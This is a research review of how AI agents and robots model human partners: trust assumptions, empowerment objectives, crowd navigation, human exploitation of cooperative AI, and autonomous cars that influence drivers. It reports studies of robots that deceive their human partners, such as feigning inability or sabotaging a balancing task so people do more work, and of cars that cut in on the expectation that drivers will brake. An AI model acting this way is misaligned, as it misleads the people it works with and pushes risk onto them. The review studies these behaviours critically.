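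*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens. The simulated partners include copies saved early, midway and late in training, so some are much less skilled than others. The agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like after the next step, which it can't do well without predicting what its partner will do.

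They asked 73 people to play with this agent and five others, in random order, in two kitchens. Theirs had the highest average score, although it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the others had. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. When Zhang and colleagues examined the agent's internal state, they found information about the partner's next move and skill. The 2019 agent learned how people play on average, while this one also picks up how its current partner plays, which is closer to what the companion needs.

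High scores don't show that the person and agent are learning to work together, though. In the Overcooked studies in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from one episode to the next, while the performance of human-AI pairs stayed constant. People paired with the AI tended to deliver the dishes and do less of the onion work, but this division of labour had no visible effect on the score.

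A competent and well-meaning partner may also want something the agent doesn't expect. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of someone who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained with a varied set of high-scoring partners added onions to the tomatoes, which made a worthless soup. The paper proposes also training the agent with partners who have different preferences, even if those preferences lower the score.

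All of these agents learned with partners who were trying to cook, so the results are evidence about estimating a partner's skill, habits and tastes, but not about recognising a partner who wants to disable the agent. The companion has to estimate the player's intentions as well as these traits, because either a careless or a deliberate shot could kill it. Three harmless rounds in an empty room suggest that the player doesn't want to shoot it, but they are weak evidence about the player's aim during a fight.

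### A human model chosen for its incentives

So far, a better human model has meant a more accurate one. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, chose part of their model for a different reason. Their robot tries to increase people's power, which they measure by how reliably people can reach a wide range of possible goals. To predict what people will do, the robot assumes that they expect the worst from it:

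value of h for goal g = average over other people's actions of [ min over r of the expected success from h and r ]

Here h is the person's action and r is the robot's. The minimum is over only the robot actions that its earlier commitments still allow. The person in this model is as cautious about the robot as a worst-case planner is about a human, except that the robot can limit how bad the worst case is by making commitments.

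Heitzig and Potham write that this assumption is "not for realism". It gives the robot a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons correctly or promising to respond to a command in a certain way.

Suppose a person can fetch an object alone, with a 50% chance of success, or ask the robot, which would succeed 90% of the time. If the robot has promised nothing, the person expects it to ignore the request and goes alone. If the robot has committed itself to fetching things on request, the person asks. The robot would have helped in either case, but only the promise gets the person to ask. Heitzig and Potham calculate a person's power as

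power = log₂ Σ over g of (probability of reaching g)²

If four such objects are the possible goals, the promise raises the person's power from log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits to log₂(4 × 0.9²) = 1.70 bits. The robot doesn't need to know which object the person wants.

The robot uses the worst-case belief only to predict what people will choose. It calculates their chance of success from what it will actually do. People in the model also act partly out of habit and sometimes choose badly, so they are not perfect worst-case planners. The worst-case assumption lets the robot predict people's behaviour before working out its own plan, which avoids a circular calculation.

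The disadvantage is that real people may be far less cautious than the model predicts. Someone who already relies on a robot might step into its path instead of keeping clear. To avoid accidents, the robot would need a more realistic forecast, even if the pessimistic one gives it good reasons to make promises.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham replaced the worst-case belief with the designer's own model of how people pursue each possible goal, which could include their habits, social norms and limited reasoning. The modeled people don't know the robot's plan, but they can respond to what they have seen it do. For example, someone may stop asking for help after the robot has ignored three requests, or ask more often if it has always helped.

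A designer could base such a model on observations of real people, which was not possible with a belief fixed in advance. But the robot's incentives now depend on the designer's model. If the people in the model ask for help equally often whether or not the robot has kept its promises, keeping promises will not make them ask more often.

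## Whether trust produces cooperation

A player who sees a companion run away has little reason to wait for it. A companion that expects poor teamwork may therefore help cause it, and one that expects good teamwork might encourage it. This would be a strong argument for the trust assumption, because trusting people would make them more trustworthy.

### The stag hunt

Game theorists study this possibility with the *stag hunt*, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters separately choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4 points. A hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

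| Expectation about the partner | Chance that the partner hunts the stag | Value of the stag | Value of the hare | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0 | 0 | 3 | Hare |
| Uniform-random | 1/2 | 2 | 3 | Hare |
| Trust | 1 | 4 | 3 | Stag |

If the points measured empowerment, the trust function from 2016 would produce the last row. It would remove the hare from the partner's predicted choices, because a partner who chose it would leave the stag hunter with 0 points. More generally, the stag is the better choice when 4p > 3, where p is the believed chance that the partner also hunts it, so the break-even point is 75%.

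In a stag hunt, two worst-case planners both hunt hares and two trusting agents both hunt the stag, so the agents in each pair predict each other correctly. The worst-case planners each earn one point less per round than the trusting agents, but neither can gain by switching alone, and nothing they observe would suggest that their predictions were too pessimistic.

In the stag hunt, a hunter who expects the other to take part wants to join in. Trust doesn't help in the same way if the partner gains by betraying it. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, so expecting the partner to cooperate gives the player no reason to cooperate in return.

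An agent's forecast also has no effect on a partner who can't see the agent act on it. Suppose a wary hunter estimates the chance that its partner will hunt the stag by counting past rounds, starting as if it had seen one stag hunt in two rounds. If its partner hunts the stag every time, the estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and then 4/5, so the wary hunter joins in on the fourth round. By then the partner has given up three hares, worth 9 points, and needs nine rounds of hunting together to make up for them.

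The partner may not be that patient. If it also estimates trust by counting past rounds, and starts as if it had seen four stag hunts in five rounds, seeing the other hunter choose hares once lowers its estimate from 80% to 67%. It then switches to hares just as the other hunter's estimate is rising, and the two never hunt stag together.

### Expecting others to hold back

*Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control* (Guckelsberger and Polani, 2014) tested expectations in a harsher setting, where three simulated agents shared a store of food. The store held at most 12 units, and each meal used 2. Missing a meal put a satisfied agent "in need" and killed an agent that was already in need, so each agent had to eat at least every second round. The agents took turns to eat or idle, choosing whichever gave them more expected empowerment. They could see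 their own condition and the size of the store, but not each other.

The researchers gave all three agents the same initial expectation, either that the others would be greedy and eat every round or that they would be restrained and eat only as often as necessary. They ran each combination of the two expectations, 27 levels of scarcity and eight lookaheads 50 times, for a total of 21,600 simulations of eight rounds each.

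When food was too scarce for all three agents to last eight rounds, many more were alive after four rounds if they had expected restraint, but by the end, what they had expected made little difference.

A simple calculation shows why the halfway count looks so favourable. Suppose the store starts full, with six meals, and never refills. Three agents that eat every round empty it in two rounds, are in need after the third and die in the fourth. Three agents that eat every other round empty it in the third round and die in the fifth. A count after round four finds the first group all dead and the second all alive, although restraint keeps the second group alive only one round longer. An agent needs four meals to last all eight rounds, so six meals could keep at most one agent alive to the end.

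The simulated agents were not strictly greedy or restrained. In severe scarcity, expecting greed could make them give up rather than act greedily. With a full store that never refilled and a lookahead of 6, an agent that expected greed had zero empowerment in every state, because it predicted the same outcome whatever it did. Eating and idling scored the same, so it might starve even when it could have eaten. An agent that expected restraint had up to 0.64 bits of empowerment, enough to give it a reason to prefer one action over the other.

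Guckelsberger and Polani concluded that agents seem to behave most efficiently when they assume that their peers act in the way that would be best for the group. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because they represented restraint as a 50% chance of eating and a 50% chance of idling. With only two actions, this is the uniform-random model. The greedy expectation is close to the worst-case model, since every meal the others take is one the agent can't have. The experiment therefore shows that a random forecast can be better than a very pessimistic one. No agent made a trust assumption, which would have ruled out the others taking the last meal from an agent in need.

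All the agents in a run shared one expectation, so the simulations also don't show how an agent that expected restraint would do among agents that expected greed. It might save food that the others would then eat. The agents did revise their forecasts when the store differed from what they had predicted, but only by 0.1 at a time. Guckelsberger and Polani chose that step size so that learning would not erase the initial difference.

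### A supportive companion without support

The 2016 companion helped the player in scenes its designers had built to test particular behaviours. *A quantitative study of interactions*, a master's thesis at Aalto University, is a better test of whether coupled empowerment maximisation helps in general. It covers 39,240 games on 120 maps with varying rules. A program played the human's part using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations of a game before choosing a move.

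The player scored fewer points with the companion whose settings were meant to make it antagonistic than with a character that acted at random. The settings meant to make the companion supportive produced no supportive behaviour. The settings changed how often both characters chose each action, so the companion affected the game but did not help the player win.

One possible reason is that hindering someone takes less knowledge than helping them. Closing off almost any of the player's options may lower the score, while opening new ones helps only if the player needs them. Empowerment doesn't measure which options lead to points. The player was also a program that searched for its own best moves, so it may have needed less help than a person would.

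This is evidence that a positive weight on the player's empowerment is not enough to produce useful help. The reported comparisons are between different settings of the companion, not between companions with and without the trust function, so they do not test trust directly.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

People in a busy corridor make room for one another. If a robot's planner doesn't account for this, it may classify every path forward as unsafe, and the robot then stops or makes pointless detours. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*.

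Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause analysed the problem in 2010, and Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, repeated the argument ten years later. The usual explanation was that forecasts of where people will walk become less certain further into the future, until the places where someone might be cover the whole route. Researchers therefore tried to make each person's forecast more precise. But the cost of the robot's best plan can't be lower than

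E[ min over r of J(r | z) ]

where r is a path for the robot, z is everything the people will do, and J is the cost of the path, including the danger of collisions. This is the average cost for a robot that knows the future perfectly. In a dense crowd even this can be too high, because the people may be walking too close together for the robot to pass. They would move apart if they saw it coming, but a forecast that leaves out the robot also leaves out the gap they would make.

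The opposite mistake is to predict that everyone will give way. A robot that predicts this plans as if it controlled the crowd, and Trautman and Krause warned that such a robot would be obnoxious, overaggressive and possibly dangerous.

Their remedy was to forecast the robot's path and everyone else's together:

p(r, f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ ψ × p(r) × p(f₁) × … × p(fₙ)

Each f is one person's path. The separate probabilities describe where each person, and the robot, would go if nobody else were there. The factor ψ makes combinations of paths less likely if they bring anyone too close together. For every pair and every moment, it includes a term

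1 − α × exp(−d / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly closeness counts. The term is near 1 when they are far apart. If α is 1, it falls to 0 when they are in the same place. The robot finds the most likely combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path and then repeats the calculation with new observations.

Suppose a robot and a person are walking straight at each other and need a metre between their paths to pass. Alone, each would go straight with probability 0.5, move half a metre aside with probability 0.4, or move a full metre aside with probability 0.1. Assume they move to opposite sides. The joint model rules out any combination that leaves less than a metre between them. The most likely remaining combination is for both to move half a metre, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 before rescaling,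 compared with 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for one going straight while the other moves a full metre.

| The robot's forecast | What the robot does | Space if the person moves half a metre |
|---|---|---|
| The person ignores the robot | Moves a metre, or stops if there is no room | 1.5 metres |
| The person gives way | Goes straight | 0.5 metres, too little |
| Both make room | Moves half a metre | 1 metre |

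Like the trust assumption, the joint model largely excludes the possibility that the person will walk into the robot. But it includes the robot's part in avoiding a collision, whereas the 2016 rule deletes a harmful action from the forecast whatever the companion does. People's interests also support the joint model more firmly, since most people want to avoid a collision for their own sake.

### Trials in a cafeteria

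Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the joint model in a university cafeteria at lunchtime in 2013 (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*). A wheeled robot had to travel 6 metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain while overhead cameras tracked the crowd. People hardly noticed the robot in its original form, so the researchers built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They completed 488 runs over about three months, including 85 in which a person steered the robot by remote control.

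They compared planners that used the joint model with a noncooperative planner that forecast each person's path separately. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, at which point an operator stopped the robot. The noncooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of its runs. The joint-model planner that assumed a single destination for each person was unsafe in 28%, and the one that allowed for several was unsafe in 19%.

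These totals exaggerate the difference, because the noncooperative planner did more of its runs in dense crowds, where every planner did worse. Trautman and colleagues also reported results for each range of crowd density. The last column below uses those results to estimate how often each planner would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of crowds as the noncooperative planner.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Estimate for the same mix of crowds |
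|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint model, one destination per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint model, several destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The estimates are rough because some of the ranges contain only a few runs. They still favour the joint model, but they suggest that the better version is about twice as safe as the noncooperative planner, rather than three times as safe.

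The cooperative planner that assumed one destination per person is the more informative comparison. It was safer than the noncooperative planner, even though the noncooperative planner allowed for several destinations and so forecast each person's individual movement better. Expecting people to make room seems to have mattered more for safety than knowing where they were going.

A more cautious *reactive* planner drove straight towards the goal and slowed or stopped whenever a collision was likely. It was always safe by design, but in denser crowds it stopped until people had cleared, and it completed no runs at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre. The joint model with several destinations was nearly as fast as the human operators at most densities.

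Trautman and colleagues also explain how the forecast affected the crowd. The noncooperative planner found few safe paths through the middle, so the robot crept along the walls, where its control was not precise enough to steer safely. The robot with the joint model moved into the crowd, and people responded by making room. When its path was blocked, it kept turning to look for a way through, which gave people a clue to what it was trying to do, whereas a stopped robot might be waiting for someone or switched off.

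This is the best evidence here that expecting cooperation can help produce it. The robot gave people a chance to do what they would normally do for one another, rather than making them kinder. The setting was favourable, though. Signs warned of the robot, an operator stayed within a few metres of it, and people had nothing to gain by getting in its way. One person kept stepping in front of it for fun, and the robot kept turning to find a way past. Above about 0.8 people per square metre, even the joint model consistently failed.

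### Crowds that cannot answer back

Trials with real crowds are slow and expensive, so researchers often use recordings or simulations. Trautman and Patel removed one pedestrian at a time from a recording of a busy walkway and gave the robot that person's start and destination. In 5% of 181 runs on parts of these routes, the robot using their full joint model came closer to someone than any two people had come to each other. With a reactive planner, it did so in 24% of runs, and its paths averaged 12.1 metres, compared with 8.7 metres for the people it replaced.

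People in a recording can't make room for the robot, so the test measures only how well the robot fits into a crowd that ignores it. Some of them had already made room for the person the researchers removed, so the robot benefits from their cooperation only if it takes a route like that person's.

Simulated people can have the opposite fault of being too accommodating. A simpler version of the joint model had no collisions in a simulated crowd but came dangerously close to people in 17% of runs on the recording. Another planner, trained by trial and error, had no collisions in its developers' simulations but also came dangerously close in 17% of runs on the recording. Trautman and Patel concluded that a robot will be too aggressive if it overestimates people's flexibility and too cautious if it underestimates it. A simulation with very obliging people would therefore make trust look better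 than it is.

Assuming that everyone will do their share evidently does not ensure that a robot reaches its goal, even among simulated people who follow the same rule. In *In Search of a Lost Metric*, Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025) judged robots by how much empowerment they leave to the people around them. They ran 500 simulated trials with each of four planners, in which a robot and several people started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The simulated people used a rule called ORCA, under which those about to collide share the work of avoiding each other. A robot using the same rule, with no extra safety margin, reached its goal in only 46% of trials, compared with 99% for a robot that had learned by trial and error and 5% for one that drove in a straight line.

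People's empowerment fell as they converged on the centre and rose again as they separated. It also differed significantly between planners, so the measure reflects something about how a robot behaves. But a collision ended the trial early, so the rest of the crossing did not count towards the average. As Baddam and colleagues acknowledge, a planner with a low success rate can therefore still score well on empowerment. The measure needs to be read alongside the number of collisions.

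Other recent robots rely less on a fixed assumption about how cooperative people are. The 2026 crowd robot of Guo and colleagues, described in the previous section, widens its safety margin when its forecasts have been wrong. This could limit the harm from overestimating how much people will cooperate, although a robot that keeps its distance may also give them less reason to make room.

### When cooperation leaves someone out

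A companion and its player, or a robot and the person it works for, can work well together at someone else's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a simulated assistant that helps a user while a bystander shares the same small grid. The user and bystander are both programs that walk to goals, which reappear elsewhere once reached. The assistant can move boxes that block their way.

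Some assistants were trained to increase the user's empowerment, and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. Neither aim gave any weight to the bystander. The bystander counted as *disempowered* if their actions had less influence on later states than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened, out of 100 layouts in each row.

| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
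|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants disempowered bystanders without having hostile aims. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Whether this second case counts as disempowerment depends on the baseline, since an assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped person by accident. Blocking someone's way and failing to free them both count here, though many people would judge them differently.

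The assistant that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated those movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment by assuming that the bystander moves at random, so, they argue, it had already allowed for the bystander's movements and had no incentive to stop them.

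If this is right, the uniform-random model protected the bystander, although the same model made the 2016 companion flee. But the explanation has to assume that the assistant still forecasts random movement for a frozen bystander. Otherwise, the assistant should have an incentive to freeze the bystander, because random movement by others lowers the user's empowerment. The two assistants also had different aims, so the results don't isolate the effect of the forecast.

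More capable assistants sometimes did less harm. Among assistants that increased the user's empowerment, those that could move any box disempowered the bystander less often than those that had to stand next to a box to move it. This may be because they had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

Yang and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees disempowerment. Some actions help the user and reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least δ bits over time. If the trained assistant takes η more of these actions than the random one, with later actions counting for less, the bystander's total loss from them is at least ηδ bits. The bystander ends up worse off whenever this exceeds all the gains from the assistant's other actions. For example, if η is 10 and δ is 0.2, the loss outweighs any gains below 2 bits, so an assistant can do serious harm through many small favours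 to the user.

In a preliminary test of the obvious remedy, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached a goal. The designer then has to decide how much each person should count, and forecasting either person's behavior more trustingly would not settle that.

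## What happens when trust is misplaced

A player might shoot the companion out of malice, hit it by accident in a fight, or fire without knowing it is there. The companion dies in each case, but different precautions would have saved it. Only distance or cover helps against a hostile player. The companion needs to keep clear of a careless player only while there is shooting. If a player means well but hasn't noticed the companion, it could save itself by making a noise.

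The 2016 trust function treats these players alike because it doesn't depend on why a player shoots. Salge and Polani consider this an advantage, since a robot that doesn't have to guard against "friendly fire" can focus on "actual possible threats".

### Is friendly fire a real threat?

The argument works if people are much less dangerous to the agent than everything else around it. Suppose the companion has to choose between a square where an enemy has a 5% chance of killing it and a square that is safe from the enemy but in the player's line of fire. The trusting companion always picks the second square. If the player hits it by mistake 1% of the time, this is the right choice, and a companion that models the player as uniformly random, and so expects a shot 20% of the time, would wrongly move towards the enemy. But the risk of friendly fire depends on the player and the situation. In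 a crowded fight the player might hit the companion 10% of the time, and then the trusting companion has doubled its risk of dying.

Even when accidents are rare, a companion that leaves them out of its forecast ignores precautions that have no downside. The trusting companion in the earlier example had no preference between the line of fire and a diagonal square, but even a 1% chance of a shot in its forecast would have made it step aside.

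The rule does worst with a player who hasn't noticed the companion. If the forecast gives the player a 20% chance of shooting when they haven't seen the companion and a 1% chance when they have, making a noise raises the value of staying from 1.86 to 2.30 bits. With the trust function, staying is worth 2.32 bits either way, so the companion has no reason to make a noise, even though this is probably the easiest of these accidents to prevent.

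Salge and Polani also wanted to apply the assumption to real robots, where a mistake can have worse consequences. A collision that disables a robot may also injure the person, so a forecast that leaves out the collision misses the injury too.

### People who exploit cooperative machines

People can harm a trusting agent simply because they gain by it, even if few players want to destroy a helpful companion. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested how readily people do this. In nine experiments, 1,975 people from an online labour market played games for money. Each person played once, with either an anonymous human or an AI, and knew which it was. In the main experiments, the AI cooperated as often as people had in the same position.

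In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then either shares, which gives both 70, or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. The researchers also used the Prisoner's Dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt, and designed a game called Reciprocity. In its last move, a player decides whether to repay a partner who has taken a risk for them with nothing extra to gain.

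| Game | Does the participant gain by letting down a cooperative partner? | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | No | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | Yes | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | Yes | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | No | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last move | Yes | 43% | 22% |

People expected the AI to cooperate. Among second players in the Trust game, 83% expected cooperation from an AI and 79% expected it from a human. People also don't seem to have wanted to beat a machine for its own sake. In the stag hunt, letting the partner down would have put them ahead of it but earned them fewer points, and they cooperated with the AI about as often as with people. In Reciprocity, those who exploited a kind partner felt much less guilty if it was an AI.

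The evidence is strongest for the Trust game, where the gap is very large. The differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are statistically significant only because the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in one direction. Both would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. The AI's points also benefited nobody in the main experiments. In later experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. However, an institution may arouse less sympathy than a particular person would.

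These results apply only in part to the companion. *Committing to interdependence* (Razin and Feigh, 2021) lists the conditions game theorists usually require for a trust game. One is temptation, meaning that the trusted party would gain by betrayal. A player usually gains nothing by shooting a helpful companion, so the stag hunt may be a better comparison, and in that game the difference between humans and AI was not significant. The player can be tempted, however, when the companion blocks a corridor or carries something the player wants.

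In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the original American participants. In Japan, 56% of second players in the Trust game cooperated with an AI and 66% with a human, but the difference was not significant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two rates were almost identical. Japanese participants who exploited an AI reported more guilt than Americans who did so, with an average of 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

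The researchers' claim that exploitation is absent in Japan is too strong, because their study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed. The evidence that Japanese second players cooperated with an AI more often than American ones did is much better (p = 0.006).

American and Japanese participants differed enough in how often they shared to change what an AI should do. The first player in the Trust game can end it at once and take 30 points, so trusting pays off only if the second player shares more than 43% of the time (30/70). An AI that trusted everyone would have averaged about 24 points with the American participants and 39 with the Japanese ones.

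More recent experiments use large language models as partners. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people facing an AI made decisions that lowered payoffs in all five games tested. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found an exception. Their 1,152 participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round, and could exchange messages before choosing. The language models had instructions to be cooperative, selfish or fair, where "fair" meant balancing their own interest against the common one.

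The cooperative agents kept their promises and almost always cooperated, but people cooperated with them less than with other people. Only the fair agents, which occasionally broke a promise, received about as much cooperation as humans did. Participants also expected others to cooperate with the fair agents, but were split on whether others would cooperate with the cooperative ones. An agent that cooperates unconditionally may leave people unsure whether the normal response is to cooperate in return or to take advantage of it.

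Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most when agents broke a small share of their promises. The agents also differed in their instructions and in what they wrote, so this result doesn't show that breaking promises makes people more cooperative. People met a new partner each round, so the fair agents could not have been teaching any one person to cooperate.

Studies of driving are consistent with the game results. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers were more likely to refuse the right of way to an autonomous vehicle than to a human driver. Karpus and colleagues warned in 2021 that people might exploit AI more readily if companies and lawmakers announced that it would be benevolent by default. A trust assumption could therefore become less accurate once it is widely known.

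### Cars that count on people to brake

A machine can also exploit people. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, wanted to make autonomous cars less defensive. Most planners at the time predicted where other drivers would go and kept out of their way. Theirs also predicts how a driver will respond to the car:

u_R = the car's plan that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

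Here x is the current situation, R_R is the value of the outcome to the car, and u_H*(u_R) is the response the human would find best if the car followed plan u_R. The estimate of what drivers value comes from examples of human driving. For each possible plan, the program finds the driver's best response and then scores the two together.

In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treats the human's car as a moving obstacle merges behind it. A car with the new planner predicts that the driver will brake to avoid a crash, so it merges in front. Nobody programmed the car to cut in. The planner also found that the car could block two lanes to move a driver into a third, or back up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first.

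The user study suggested that the car could change real drivers' behaviour in the ways intended. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the method so that the car could also test drivers, for example by inching forward to learn how attentive they are or how they drive. In the experiments, testing drivers worked significantly better than just watching them, and planning around people's responses was more efficient than treating them as obstacles. However, a plan that is more efficient for the car can be worse for the driver.

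The method relies on a kind of trust. The car doesn't need drivers to be kind, but it does need them to notice it and look after themselves. Suppose merging in front is worth 3 points to the car if the driver brakes and −100 if the driver doesn't, while merging behind is always worth 1. If p is the probability that the driver brakes, merging in front is better when

3p − 100(1 − p) > 1

which requires p to be above 98.1%. A driver who fails to brake one time in 50 is already too unreliable, yet a planner that expects the best response every time would cut in. A real car could abandon the merge partway, which would lower the threshold, but only if it noticed in time that the driver wasn't braking.

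There is a reasonable defence of cars that influence people. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of this work, points out that human drivers also nudge into a lane to make others slow down, and describes using influence to make driving safer. A car that never influenced other drivers might wait a long time to join a busy road. It is harder to decide how much inconvenience the car should be allowed to cause.

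### Charging the car for inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that cars planned in this way had started to cut people off and inch forward at intersections. They added a penalty to the car's costs:

total cost = the car's own cost + λ × max(0, the human's cost − the human's cost in a comparison case)

The number λ sets how courteous the car is. Taking the maximum with zero means that the car pays for making things worse for the human but gets no credit for making them better. Sun and colleagues tried three comparison cases:

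- the car is not there
- the car does everything it can to help the human
- the car carries on as it was

If merging in front lowers the driver's score by 4 points in the example above, and merging behind does not lower it, the car will merge behind when λ is greater than 0.5, even if it is certain that the driver would brake.

In simulations, more courteous cars left larger gaps when they merged in front of a human driver, and merged behind if the human was driving fast enough. A courteous car also waited for an oncoming driver to pass before turning left, while a selfish one turned at once and made the driver brake. When a human wanted to turn right into the car's path, the courteous car's behavior depended on the comparison case. If the comparison was a car that carried on as it was, the courteous car went first, because the human would have had to slow down anyway. With either of the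 other comparisons, it let the human go first.

The penalty changes how much the car values the driver's convenience, but the car still predicts that the driver will make the best response to its plan. Sun and colleagues say their approach allows for human irrationality, meaning that people mind losses more than they enjoy gains. That allowance doesn't cover a driver who is looking at a phone. A larger gap would give that driver more time to react, but a courteous car could still be wrong about whether the driver will react.

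*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) instead penalises any change in the other driver's predicted behaviour, measured by comparing the probabilities of the driver's actions with and without the car present. This is simpler in one way, since the car doesn't need to work out whether the driver is worse off, but it also penalises changes the driver welcomes, such as speeding up when the car makes room.

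Another approach is to learn how selfish each driver is. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported on a method by Wilko Schwarting, Daniela Rus and others that estimates this from how people drive. Across 92 merges by human drivers, it reduced prediction errors by 25%. A car could use such an estimate to avoid cutting in front of someone unlikely to yield, or to find the most obliging driver to cut in front of. Better predictions of people's generosity make the car more considerate only if its planning objective also includes how its actions affect them.

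The other drivers should judge whether an automated car's courtesy works. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) proposes measuring how safe people feel around the car, how hard they have to work and how they rate its driving, as well as whether merges succeed. Its simulator study used encounters between two human drivers as the baseline, which seems right because drivers already tolerate some pushiness from one another.

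### When the human does the trusting

A robot can exploit a person's belief that its actions are honest. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a robot and a person setting a table. The robot could carry two plates but brings only one, so the person concludes that it has trouble carrying more and fetches the rest. In one version, a person who suspects the trick leaves the robot to bring all four plates and scores 4 points. A trusting person carries two plates and scores 2 points, and the table ends up with only three plates.

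Losey and Sadigh also asked ten people to balance a pole on a cart with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped, while the other sometimes pushed the pole off balance to make the person take over. People did more of the work with the second robot, though the pole stayed upright for less time. They also tended to believe, wrongly, that this robot wasn't trying to keep the pole upright. Motivating someone to take part can be useful, and in a separate simulation the deception improved the outcome for both sides. But the person can't easily tell whether a robot is misleading them for their own good or to save itself effort.

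### Limiting the damage

One safeguard is to trust someone only if the believed probability that they will prove trustworthy exceeds a threshold. Razin and Feigh describe this rule, which the roboticist Alan Wagner proposed. The 2016 trust function also has a threshold, but it applies to how likely an action is to kill the companion, not how likely the player is to take it.

A single threshold can't suit every situation, because the stakes differ. Trusting the human is worthwhile when the probability of cooperation is above 43% in the Trust game, about 86% for the companion in the basic example and 98.1% for the merging car. With a threshold of 90%, the car would cut in front of a driver who brakes only 95% of the time. A designer could calculate the threshold from the stakes in each situation, but this is the same as estimating a model of the human and comparing expected values. It loses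 the main attraction of the trust assumption, which is that the agent needs no estimate of what a stranger will do.

Another safeguard is to withdraw trust after a violation, but permanent withdrawal punishes accidents too harshly. A player who hits the companion by mistake in 2% of rounds has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50 rounds, and would then lose the companion's trust for good. Temporary withdrawal does much less harm. The table gives the average empowerment per round for the basic example, in a game that revives the companion after each round.

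| What the companion does | Player who always shoots | Player who hits it in 2% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always stays close | 0 bits | 2.28 bits |
| Keeps away for nine rounds after each hit | 1.80 bits | 2.23 bits |
| Always keeps away | 2 bits | 2 bits |

If the companion keeps away for nine rounds after being shot, it loses very little with the careless player and avoids most of what it would lose to the hostile one. But the companion has to survive the first shot, which a real robot might not. A patient opponent can also behave well until a betrayal would gain the most. And if the player shot the companion because they didn't see it, staying away doesn't make it easier to see when it returns.

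A designer can also trust people in general but plan for the worst where someone could get hurt, as the safety filters described earlier do. The merging car could still expect drivers to make room, but it would cut in only if it could avoid a crash when they didn't. This gives up some of the efficiency that Sadigh and colleagues gained, especially in heavy traffic, where there may be no gap large enough for the car to merge without relying on anyone. It also wouldn't protect the companion, because no person is hurt when a player shoots it.

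Such a limit can also make a machine easier to exploit. If drivers know that an autonomous car will always brake to avoid hitting them, they can safely cut in front of it whenever they like. A delay is better than an injury, but if everyone cuts in, the car's passengers may take a long time to get anywhere.

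## Trust and the off switch

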